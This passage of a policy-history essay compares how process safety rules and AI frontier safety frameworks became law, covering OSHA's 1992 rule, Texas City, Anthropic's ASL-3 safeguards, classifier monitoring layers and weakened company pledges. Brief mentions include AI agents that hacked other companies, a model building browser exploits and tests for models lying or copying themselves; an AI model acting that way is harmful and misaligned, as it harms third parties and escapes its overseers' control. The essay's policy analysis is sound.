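OSHA took some of the rule's wording from API's document. Its proposal had allowed companies to reconstruct missing technical information for processes that started before 1980. OSHA replaced this arbitrary date with API's language, which allowed reconstruction whenever the original information no longer existed. Oryx Energy, an oil company, said at the hearings that the proposal and API's practice were similar and would achieve the same thing.

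The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union saw that similarity as a defect. Its witness complained that the proposal would make industry "do no more than it does now". OSHA's survey only partly supports this complaint. OSHA found that some groups of companies already met particular provisions more than 75% of the time, but that no industry fully complied with all of them. Turning guidance into law therefore raised the requirements for many firms, even if the largest had written some of the guidance.

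### What employers and unions disputed

OSHA received more than 175 written comments and heard nearly 4,000 pages of testimony. Most companies supported the rule in principle. The arguments were about how specific it should be and how much say workers should have.

Training caused the same disagreement that it would cause in aviation three years later. The United Steelworkers and the International Chemical Workers Union wanted at least 80 hours of initial training for managers and supervisors of the most dangerous operations, and 40 for workers whose actions could cause an accident. Employers replied that someone repackaging chlorine needed less training than someone at a plant that made it. OSHA agreed with the employers and set no minimum. It had also proposed refresher training every year, but changed this to at least every three years.

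Unions also asked for a worker representative on the teams that analysed hazards and investigated accidents, while companies wanted to choose members for their expertise. The final rule requires at least one employee who knows the process but does not reserve a place for the union. Unions did gain the right to be consulted and to see the analyses, largely because Congress had included that right in the 1990 amendments.

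Contractors were a sensitive subject because one had been working near the release at Phillips. OSHA commissioned a study from the John Gray Institute at Lamar University, and an employers' group, the Business Roundtable, then paid two Texas universities to review it. The reviewers criticized the study's methods and advised against basing policy on it. OSHA didn't rely on the study, but it still strengthened the contractor requirements using other evidence from the hearings. Plant owners had to examine a contractor's safety record before hiring it, and contractors had to train their own workers.

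The companies won an important concession on repairs. The proposal would have required them to correct faulty equipment before using it again. They objected that stopping and restarting a plant creates its own dangers, which is true, especially for a process that normally runs continuously. The final rule allows a plant to keep running if the company takes measures to operate safely and repairs the equipment "in a safe and timely manner". An inspector who disagrees with the company's decision has to argue about what those words mean in each case.

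Some employers wanted a stricter rule on welding permits than OSHA had proposed. The proposal let a company skip the permit when the responsible manager was present. Several companies and a union organisation objected because a permit also reminds the worker of each precaution, and OSHA removed the exception.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) raised a broader objection in September 1990, doubting that the approach would work. It suggested that the rule expire after five years unless serious accidents fell substantially. It also wanted each company to use its hazard analysis to decide which other duties it needed. By the time OSHA replied, Congress had made the main duties compulsory. OSHA added that the rule would take five years to come fully into effect, so it might expire before anyone could judge it. That was a good argument against OMB's five-year limit, but a later review with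 a fixed test would have avoided the problem.

### The expected costs and benefits

OSHA expected the rule to affect 24,939 workplaces and about three million workers, not counting the three states with their own laws. It estimated the direct cost at $888.7 million a year for the first five years and $405.8 million a year for the next five. The same document gives figures $15–25 million lower elsewhere. Hazard analysis made up 53% of the initial cost and management of change another 20%.

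But OSHA also expected companies to save $719.9 million a year at first, and later $1.44 billion, through less damage, fewer stoppages and higher productivity. Savings that large would have given companies a strong commercial reason to adopt PSM without a law, yet OSHA found that no industry had fully done so. Either many managers had overlooked a profitable investment or the estimate was too high.

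The case for the rule did not depend on those savings. OSHA estimated that major accidents involving hazardous materials had killed an average of 330 people a year from 1983 to 1990. It expected the rule to prevent 132 deaths a year in the first five years and 264 a year in the next five. The direct cost per death prevented would be about $6.7 million in the first period and $1.5 million in the second, without counting the injuries prevented. If the rule were half as effective, these costs would double.

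The prediction that PSM would eventually prevent 80% of the deaths was based on thin evidence. Data from the company Air Products suggested that a comprehensive programme could cut accidents and injuries by 97.5%. A consultant who had worked with 500 companies reported that their safety programmes had improved by a median of nearly 75% after three years, but this figure did not measure accident rates. A power plant project had reduced accidents by only 56%. OSHA reasoned that the project's hazards were smaller and its programme less complete, so a comprehensive rule with legal force could reduce accidents by another 25 percentage points.

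Companies that volunteer for a safety programme are probably more committed to safety than those that wait for a law, so their results are likely to exaggerate what a rule will achieve across a whole industry. OSHA also pointed out that it had predicted similar reductions for its other rules, but those figures were also predictions, not measured results.

### Did accidents fall?

It is hard to tell from the accident record whether OSHA was right. The baseline of 330 deaths a year is partly an estimate, because the agency adjusted figures from its database using consultants' work. Over eight years, the baseline implies 2,640 deaths. The four large American accidents from that period for which OSHA gives deaths killed 45 people, less than 2% of the total. Almost all the deaths in the baseline must have come from smaller accidents or from the adjustment, so comparing it with later, unadjusted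 counts would be misleading.

Timing is another problem, because industry did not adopt PSM in a single year. Some companies began following API's practice in 1990, while others had until 1997, a year after EPA issued its own rule, to finish their last hazard analysis. Technology and production volume also changed over this period.

OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* calls the standard effective but gives no figures, and acknowledges that major incidents have continued. EPA has cited a fall in accidents from 2014 to 2023 as a sign that existing prevention programmes are sufficient. In *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, objects that 335 reportable accidents during those years had effects outside the plant. Neither figure measures the effect of the 1992 rule, because the period starts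 22 years after OSHA issued it.

### Texas City

The PSM rule had covered BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, for nearly 13 years when an explosion there killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 people on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent into the open air and exploded. The workers who died were in and around temporary trailers near the unit.

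The Chemical Safety Board found failures in several of the duties that the rule was supposed to connect. Managers let the start-up go ahead although workers had reported that the tower's level indicator and other instruments were faulty. The written procedures were out of date, and operators had come to believe they could depart from them. BP had begun a management-of-change review for placing trailers near the unit, but people moved in before the company had resolved the questions the review raised. BP also did not carry out the pre-startup review that its own procedures required, which should have cleared unnecessary people from the area.

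The board described a "check the box" mentality at the refinery, in which staff signed off on safety requirements that nobody had met. Managers had also taken comfort from a low personal injury rate. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, so it can improve while the risk of an explosion grows.

OSHA had visited the refinery after accidents and complaints, but it had never comprehensively inspected any of the 29 process units. Planned inspections were harder to organise because OSHA had decided in 1992 not to require companies to report which plants the rule covered, on the grounds that EPA would have the information. OSHA also let companies audit their own compliance and dropped a proposal to require an audit team, so a single person who knew the process could do the audit.

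OSHA fined BP more than $21 million in 2005. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million in fines, mostly because it found that BP had not made corrections it had agreed to. Texas City shows that a large company could have every part of a PSM programme on paper and still lack the protection those parts were meant to provide, though one refinery cannot show how common such failures were elsewhere.

### The attempt to modernise the rule

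In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The chemical was not on OSHA's PSM list. On 1 August President Obama ordered the agency to identify ways to modernise the standard, and in December it published a notice asking the public for information. InsuranceNewsNet's *Process Safety Management and Prevention of Major Chemical Accidents* (2013) reproduces the notice.

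The next step, a panel on the effects on small businesses, came in August 2016. According to Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived*, work on a proposal stalled when President Trump took office. OSHA resumed the work under President Biden and held a public meeting in October 2022, but did not publish a proposal. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that the agency moved the project to its list of long-term actions in September 2025. The project was still on that list in the July 2026 agenda. According to the law firm Orr & Reno, OSHA does not expect to take new regulatory action on such items within 12 months. Preparing the revision has already taken longer than it took to get from the Bhopal disaster to the original rule.

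EPA has changed its rules more often. It added requirements in 2017, repealed several of them in 2019 and expanded the rules again in March 2024, partly by requiring some plants to study whether they could use safer technology. On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 expansion. Duvall, Lanham and colleagues (2026), in *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*, note that the proposal would significantly alter duties due to begin in May 2027.

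EPA estimates that its proposed changes to the Risk Management Program would save companies about $240 million a year. The changes were still a proposal when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described them in August, and EPA planned to publish a final version late in the year. One of EPA's stated aims is to realign the requirements with OSHA's PSM standard, which dates from 1992 and which OSHA has been considering how to update since 2013.

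## How fast did AI safeguards spread from 2023 to 2026?

The American AI company Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven more developers had published one by the end of February 2025, and California made frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but no other developer has published a framework.

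A framework is mainly a set of promises by a developer to introduce stricter safeguards if tests show that a model can do particular dangerous things. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea earlier in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Seven frameworks in two weeks

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed Anthropic by publishing a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the pledge after the Seoul summit.

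The South Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic published their frameworks by early July 2024. According to Zhu's catalogue of framework versions, the other seven companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) published their first versions between 3 and 17 February 2025. xAI's first version was a draft, and the company published the final one in August.

Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar ones, which it calls a "race to the top". That may explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs before any company made a pledge in Seoul, but the rush of new policies in February 2025 looks more like companies meeting a deadline.

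Adoption then stopped. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul pledge but had not published a framework, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published something other than a framework. The remaining twelve of the 20 companies had done what they promised. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026, 19 months after the last company joined them.

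The proportion is similar among leading developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine of them. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at four: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the Seoul pledge.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

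Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, shows how a framework works. One of its capability thresholds, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

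Anthropic first had to decide when to test. It required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested. This measure combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently the developer uses it. If a new model takes twice as much computing as the last one tested, and better methods make each unit of computing 2.5 times as productive, effective compute has risen fivefold and an assessment is due.

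The assessment combined several kinds of test. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used written questions about laboratory biology, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Suppose the first group completes 55% of a planning task and the second 30%. The model clearly helps, but CBRN-3 doesn't define "significantly", so Anthropic has to judge whether a difference of 25 percentage points is enough.

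Crossing the threshold called for a stricter set of safeguards, which Anthropic named ASL-3. One part protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of Anthropic's filters. The other part is meant to stop customers from misusing the model. Anthropic (2026) described four planned layers in October 2024:

- Access controls allow only vetted partners, such as safety testers, to use the model with adjusted safeguards.
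- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and answer as it appears and block dangerous material.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A cheap model can scan them all and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
- A response team patches newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

If Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model adequately, version 2.2 committed it to further steps that included deleting the weights.

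Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not determine from its tests whether the models had crossed the threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, since knowing the answers is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

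Other developers measure the same danger differently. For its threshold, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft has four levels of risk and rates a model "high" if it gives someone of medium skill meaningful help with a known weapon. OpenAI's fixed baseline makes it easier to see how small increases in risk add up. If each developer compared its model only with the latest rival, every new model could look just slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk kept growing.

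METR's count of what the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025 shows how much they varied.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
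| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, a quarter of the total, had no capability thresholds. Without thresholds, it is hard to know which test results should lead to stronger safeguards, so these frameworks lacked the link between testing and action that METR's original idea depended on.

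### Testing before release

Developers were testing for dangerous capabilities before any of them had a framework. In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let outside evaluators from the team that later became METR examine it for signs that it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release.

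Governments then set up their own testing bodies. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and an American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

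Private evaluators also have more access than they did in 2023. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. But a June 2026 presidential order left government testing voluntary, so a developer can still decline it.

State legislators tried to make outside evaluation compulsory and mostly failed. In California, they added such a requirement to senate bill 53 (SB 53) in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started with one, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. The California law requires developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played, if any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Only Illinois requires independent auditors, who will check once a year whether a developer has complied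 with the law, a different task from testing its models for dangerous abilities.

A developer's practices and promises can move in opposite directions. In 2023, OpenAI's first framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version, in April 2025, made outside evaluation discretionary, and Zhu found that none of the 12 items in its change log mentioned this. Yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers.

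The testing itself had weaknesses. Even OpenAI's grade was only C+, and the four developers without frameworks all got an F for risk assessment. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the omission is more serious because a model tested without such techniques may look less capable than it will be when people use it. Anthropic judged the risk low and began tracking these gaps.

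### What became law

The European Union acted first. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers general-purpose AI models and requires developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

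The act doesn't require a published framework, but developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must have one. The code, completed in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also review the framework every year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

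The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the office's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that amendments adopted that summer delayed other parts of the act but not these powers.

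The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

California took a lighter approach after a stronger bill failed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

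SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to a passage of the statute reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. The law therefore made an existing custom mandatory, much as the American process safety rule drew on the oil industry's recommended practice.

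New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) writes that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the requirements may become more specific.

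Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way. The law's framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; code signatories must have a framework |
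| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year |

None of these laws specifies which filter a developer must install or which test score makes a model too dangerous to release. The three state laws mostly hold companies to rules they wrote themselves. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

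This could discourage developers from making clear promises. The state can check whether a developer ran a particular test it promised to run every six months, but there is little to check if the developer only promised to test "as appropriate". Developers can also change their promises without the state's approval, although California requires them to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days and explain the change.

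### Formal standards and the Paris Call

Standards bodies have not produced a consensus standard for frontier safety frameworks. The closest is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it. It requires a system for identifying and handling risks, but it doesn't define dangerous capabilities or the safeguards needed for them.

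European standards have taken longer. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the EU's standards bodies to write AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The standards support the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies complained that they could not prepare for the rules without them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for those rules as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, and the second is a year later.

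The EU's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, partly because the EU had a code of practice to use until a standard exists. A code is quicker to write because national standards bodies don't have to agree on it. It may also be easier to change, which is useful while testing methods are still developing.

The newest international pledge is weaker than the one made in Seoul. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the call sets no deadlines, and seven of the twelve frameworks had appeared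 around the Seoul deadline.

The next table applies the six milestones to frameworks, with separate rows for industry guidance and consensus standards.

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 2023 at the latest | METR proposes policies to deal with severe risks from AI models |
| First working use | 19 September 2023 or May 2025 | Anthropic's policy takes effect, or Anthropic first activates its ASL-3 safeguards |
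| First sharing outside the originating organisation | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| Industry guidance | May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree in Seoul on what to publish |
| Consensus standard | None for frameworks | ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general |
| Mandate adopted | June 2024 or September 2025 | EU requires developers to manage systemic risks, or California requires a framework |
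| Compliance date | 2 August 2025 or 1 January 2026 | EU or California duties begin |

The choice of dates matters as much here as it did for HAZOP. California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy, but the lag is four months if the practice began only when a developer tightened its safeguards because of a threshold. The EU's act came nine months after the policy, although the EU had been working on it since 2021 and the act doesn't name frameworks.

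### What the frameworks commit companies to

Most companies promise much less in their frameworks than safety specialists would like. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, or say that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive in charge of risk.

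The grading criteria are demanding, and an oil company might also have scored badly on them in the third year of process safety management. The criteria are also partly SaferAI's own, since Stelling and colleagues took them from an earlier proposal by some of the same people. The grades cover only what companies have written down.

A second calculation addresses part of that objection. Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and 10% on the second, while another scores 20% and 60%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%. For the real frameworks, the combined score is 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%.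 Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

### Rewriting the promises

Companies have revised their frameworks often, and as the first section noted, Zhu found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Some of the changes are easy to miss. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at the point where AI made AI development progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". In September 2025 it removed the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had set a numerical limit on how often its model could lie in a test, but later replaced it with a general description of acceptable risk.

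Zhu also checked whether developers disclosed the changes in their own explanations. In eight revisions that came with an explanation, developers did not mention 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed. They were less likely to fully disclose weakened commitments than strengthened ones.

There is no sign in these figures that California's law has made companies weaken their commitments faster. The weakened share was 78% in revisions before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, but there were too few revisions for the difference to mean much. But when Google DeepMind updated its framework again in April 2026, it strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened.

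The most important revision was the third version of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026. Zhu found that it materially changed 60 existing commitments, of which 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. It dropped the old policy's implied commitment to stop training or releasing models if Anthropic could not keep the risk acceptable. It also turned some demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from hostile governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

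Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it would fall behind, and less careful developers might set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the company also cited its own incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

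People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, reply that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused.

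Even a promise with an escape clause has some value, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. The new version puts pressure on Anthropic in other ways, by requiring it to publish a list of safety goals, against which it will grade itself, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably for this reason, though they note that the company still sets its own goals and that independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances. The ASL-3 safeguards remain in place, so customers lost no existing protection in February 2026, but they have less assurance that stronger protection will arrive before more dangerous models do.

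Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse. By July the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. Meta's new framework came out six weeks after Anthropic's, though that doesn't prove Meta was following Anthropic. For models rated high risk in testing, Meta's framework replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The same revision added 57 new commitments.

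## Was AI faster when like is compared with like?

California made frontier safety frameworks mandatory two years after Anthropic published the first one. None of the four older practices went from first being shared to a national mandate in less than about four years. AI is still the fastest under some fair adjustments but not under others, and it is the slowest if the lag is measured in generations of the technology instead of years.

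The lags people might quote for the five cases are hard to compare because each is counted from a different kind of event. TCAS took 13 years from the demonstration of its forerunner in 1974 to the law of 1987, and 19 years to the deadline for passenger aircraft. CRM took 16 years from NASA's workshop to the FAA's rule. HAZOP took up to 29 years from ICI's first study to an American rule that named it. PSM took about seven years from the founding of the chemical engineers' safety centre to OSHA's rule. AI frameworks took a little over two years from the first publication to California's compliance date.

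The next table compares all five using the same milestones. Several of the early dates are the latest possible dates for those milestones, so the true lags may be longer.

| Milestone | TCAS | CRM | HAZOP | PSM | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 1956 | 1979 | 1964 | 1985 | 2023 |
| First working use | March 1987 | Late 1970s | 1963–64 or 1968 | No single date | September 2023 or May 2025 |
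| First sharing | 1983 | 1986 | April 1974 | 1985 | September 2023 |
| First guidance or standard | 1983 | October 1990 | 1977 | January 1990 | May 2024 |
| Mandate adopted | December 1987 | December 1995 | February 1992, as one option | February 1992 | September 2025 |
| Compliance date | December 1993 | March 1998 | None | May 1992 to May 1997 | January 2026 |

The AI column uses California's law because, unlike the EU's AI Act, it requires a framework by name.

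These are the lags in years.

| Interval | TCAS | CRM | HAZOP | PSM | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to mandate | 31 | 16 | 28 | 7 | 2 |
| First working use to mandate | 0.8 | About 17 | 24 to 29 | Unknown | 2 or 0.3 |
| First sharing to mandate | 4 | 9 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Guidance to mandate | 4 | 5 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Mandate to compliance | 6 | 2.2 | None | 0.3 to 5.3 | 0.3 |

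AI is clearly the fastest on three of the five intervals. From first working use to mandate, TCAS took nine months and AI took two years, or less if the AI practice began only when Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards. The TCAS interval is short because an airline crew first tried the system late, shortly before Congress required it. In the last row, AI ties with the first group of PSM duties.

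The table also compares a state law with three federal ones. New Jersey and California passed their own chemical accident laws in 1986, a year after OSHA found the gap in its standards. Counting from when the hazard was recognized, the first state laws therefore took one year for chemical accidents and two for frontier AI. The federal comparison is unfinished, because OSHA's rule took seven years and Congress has still not required frameworks more than three years after Anthropic's first policy. So AI frameworks became law somewhere in the United States faster than any of the older practices except PSM.

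### Starting from the hazard

AI went from hazard to mandate in two years only if the hazard is dated to 2023, which is generous to AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine in time if it was pursuing the wrong purpose. California's law came 65 years after that warning, compared with the 31 years in the table for TCAS.

But the starting date for TCAS can also be moved earlier. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Stanford and Lincoln Laboratory, dates the first recorded mid-air collision to 1910. Counting from then makes the lag for TCAS 77 years. Neither that date nor Wiener's is much use, because Wiener was writing about machines in general and aircraft in 1910 did not carry paying passengers at 30,000 feet.

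A better starting point is the first clear description of the danger in a technology that companies were already selling. For AI that is probably 2023 or a year or two earlier. For PSM it could be 1974, because OSHA cited the Flixborough explosion as an example of what its rule was meant to prevent. That would lengthen PSM's lag from seven years to 18. On this basis AI's is still the fastest of the national rules, by a wider margin.

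### Writing a plan and carrying it out

A framework is a document, so a company can write one without stopping work. OSHA's rule shows how much difference this makes, because it required the same companies to do both paperwork and more demanding tasks. Emergency plans were due in May 1992, three months after OSHA signed the rule. The last hazard analyses, which needed teams of experienced people to go through every process, were due five years later. California also gave AI developers about three months, so the two timetables were about the same where the law mainly required paperwork.

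Measuring the time from a published idea to its first real use allows a closer comparison between AI and equipment or training. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after publishing its policy in September 2023. United started its CRM programme two years after the NASA workshop. Piedmont's crew first used a TCAS display four years after the first published standard. AI was still faster, though only slightly faster than CRM, and each interval comes from one pioneering company.

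We can't give a date for the rest of the AI industry, because no state law requires the safeguards that Anthropic activated. The same is true of testing by outsiders before release. OpenAI let outside evaluators examine GPT-4 in early 2023, and nearly four years later American developers can still decline such testing. TCAS was mandated nine months after its first working use, and the whole passenger fleet had it less than seven years after that first use. Outside testing has already gone longer than nine months without a mandate, but it could still become universal in less time than TCAS took to reach the whole fleet.

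### A dozen developers and thousands of plants

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks, whereas OSHA expected its rule to cover 24,939 workplaces and the FAA had to allow for training about 160,000 people. If each person had taken the 12 hours of initial training that the FAA thought most effective, the total would have been 1.9 million hours. Fitting TCAS to the fleet of about 4,000 aircraft required a similar amount of labour, two to four million hours at 500 to 1,000 hours per aircraft. Most of the six years between the TCAS law and its final deadline went on this kind of work, and AI developers had no comparable work to do.

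It is fairer to compare AI developers with only the largest firms in the older industries. Those firms also tended to adopt safety practices first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures* reported that, before OSHA's rule, larger firms generally met more of the proposed requirements than smaller ones. All 26 of the largest charter operators taught CRM voluntarily, so a count of only those firms would have shown universal adoption, even though only about 4% of the industry taught it.

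Counts of AI frameworks resemble the count of the 26 largest operators, so AI should be compared with large firms in other industries. It was still faster at publishing documents. From March 2023 to June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built every model that set a new record on an index of combined test scores kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. All three had a framework by May 2024, eight months after the first one appeared. Seven years into the FAA's voluntary training programme, only three of the ten major airlines had begun training pilots under it.

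Having few developers also makes later corrections easier. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for every customer at once. After the Überlingen collision, by contrast, more than 13 years passed before Europe required the corrected TCAS software on existing airliners.

This advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai, which had no published framework in July 2026, releases its GLM models this way. One of them scored 152 on Epoch's index in June 2026, slightly above the record that OpenAI's GPT-5 had set ten months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with a later version, GLM 5.3. The model built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached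 users. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat it with Chrome. Still, a dangerous ability can become widely available within months of first appearing at a company with a framework, whereas an airline that put off CRM training mostly endangered its own passengers.

### A duty to follow one's own rules

Suppose that in 1987 Congress had required each airline to publish a policy on avoiding collisions and follow it. An airline could have complied by promising to install TCAS, or by promising to rely on air traffic controllers and review the matter "as appropriate". Congress could have passed that law in the 1970s, long before TCAS worked. California's law is more specific, because it lists the subjects a framework must address, but it also lets developers decide how strict their safeguards should be.

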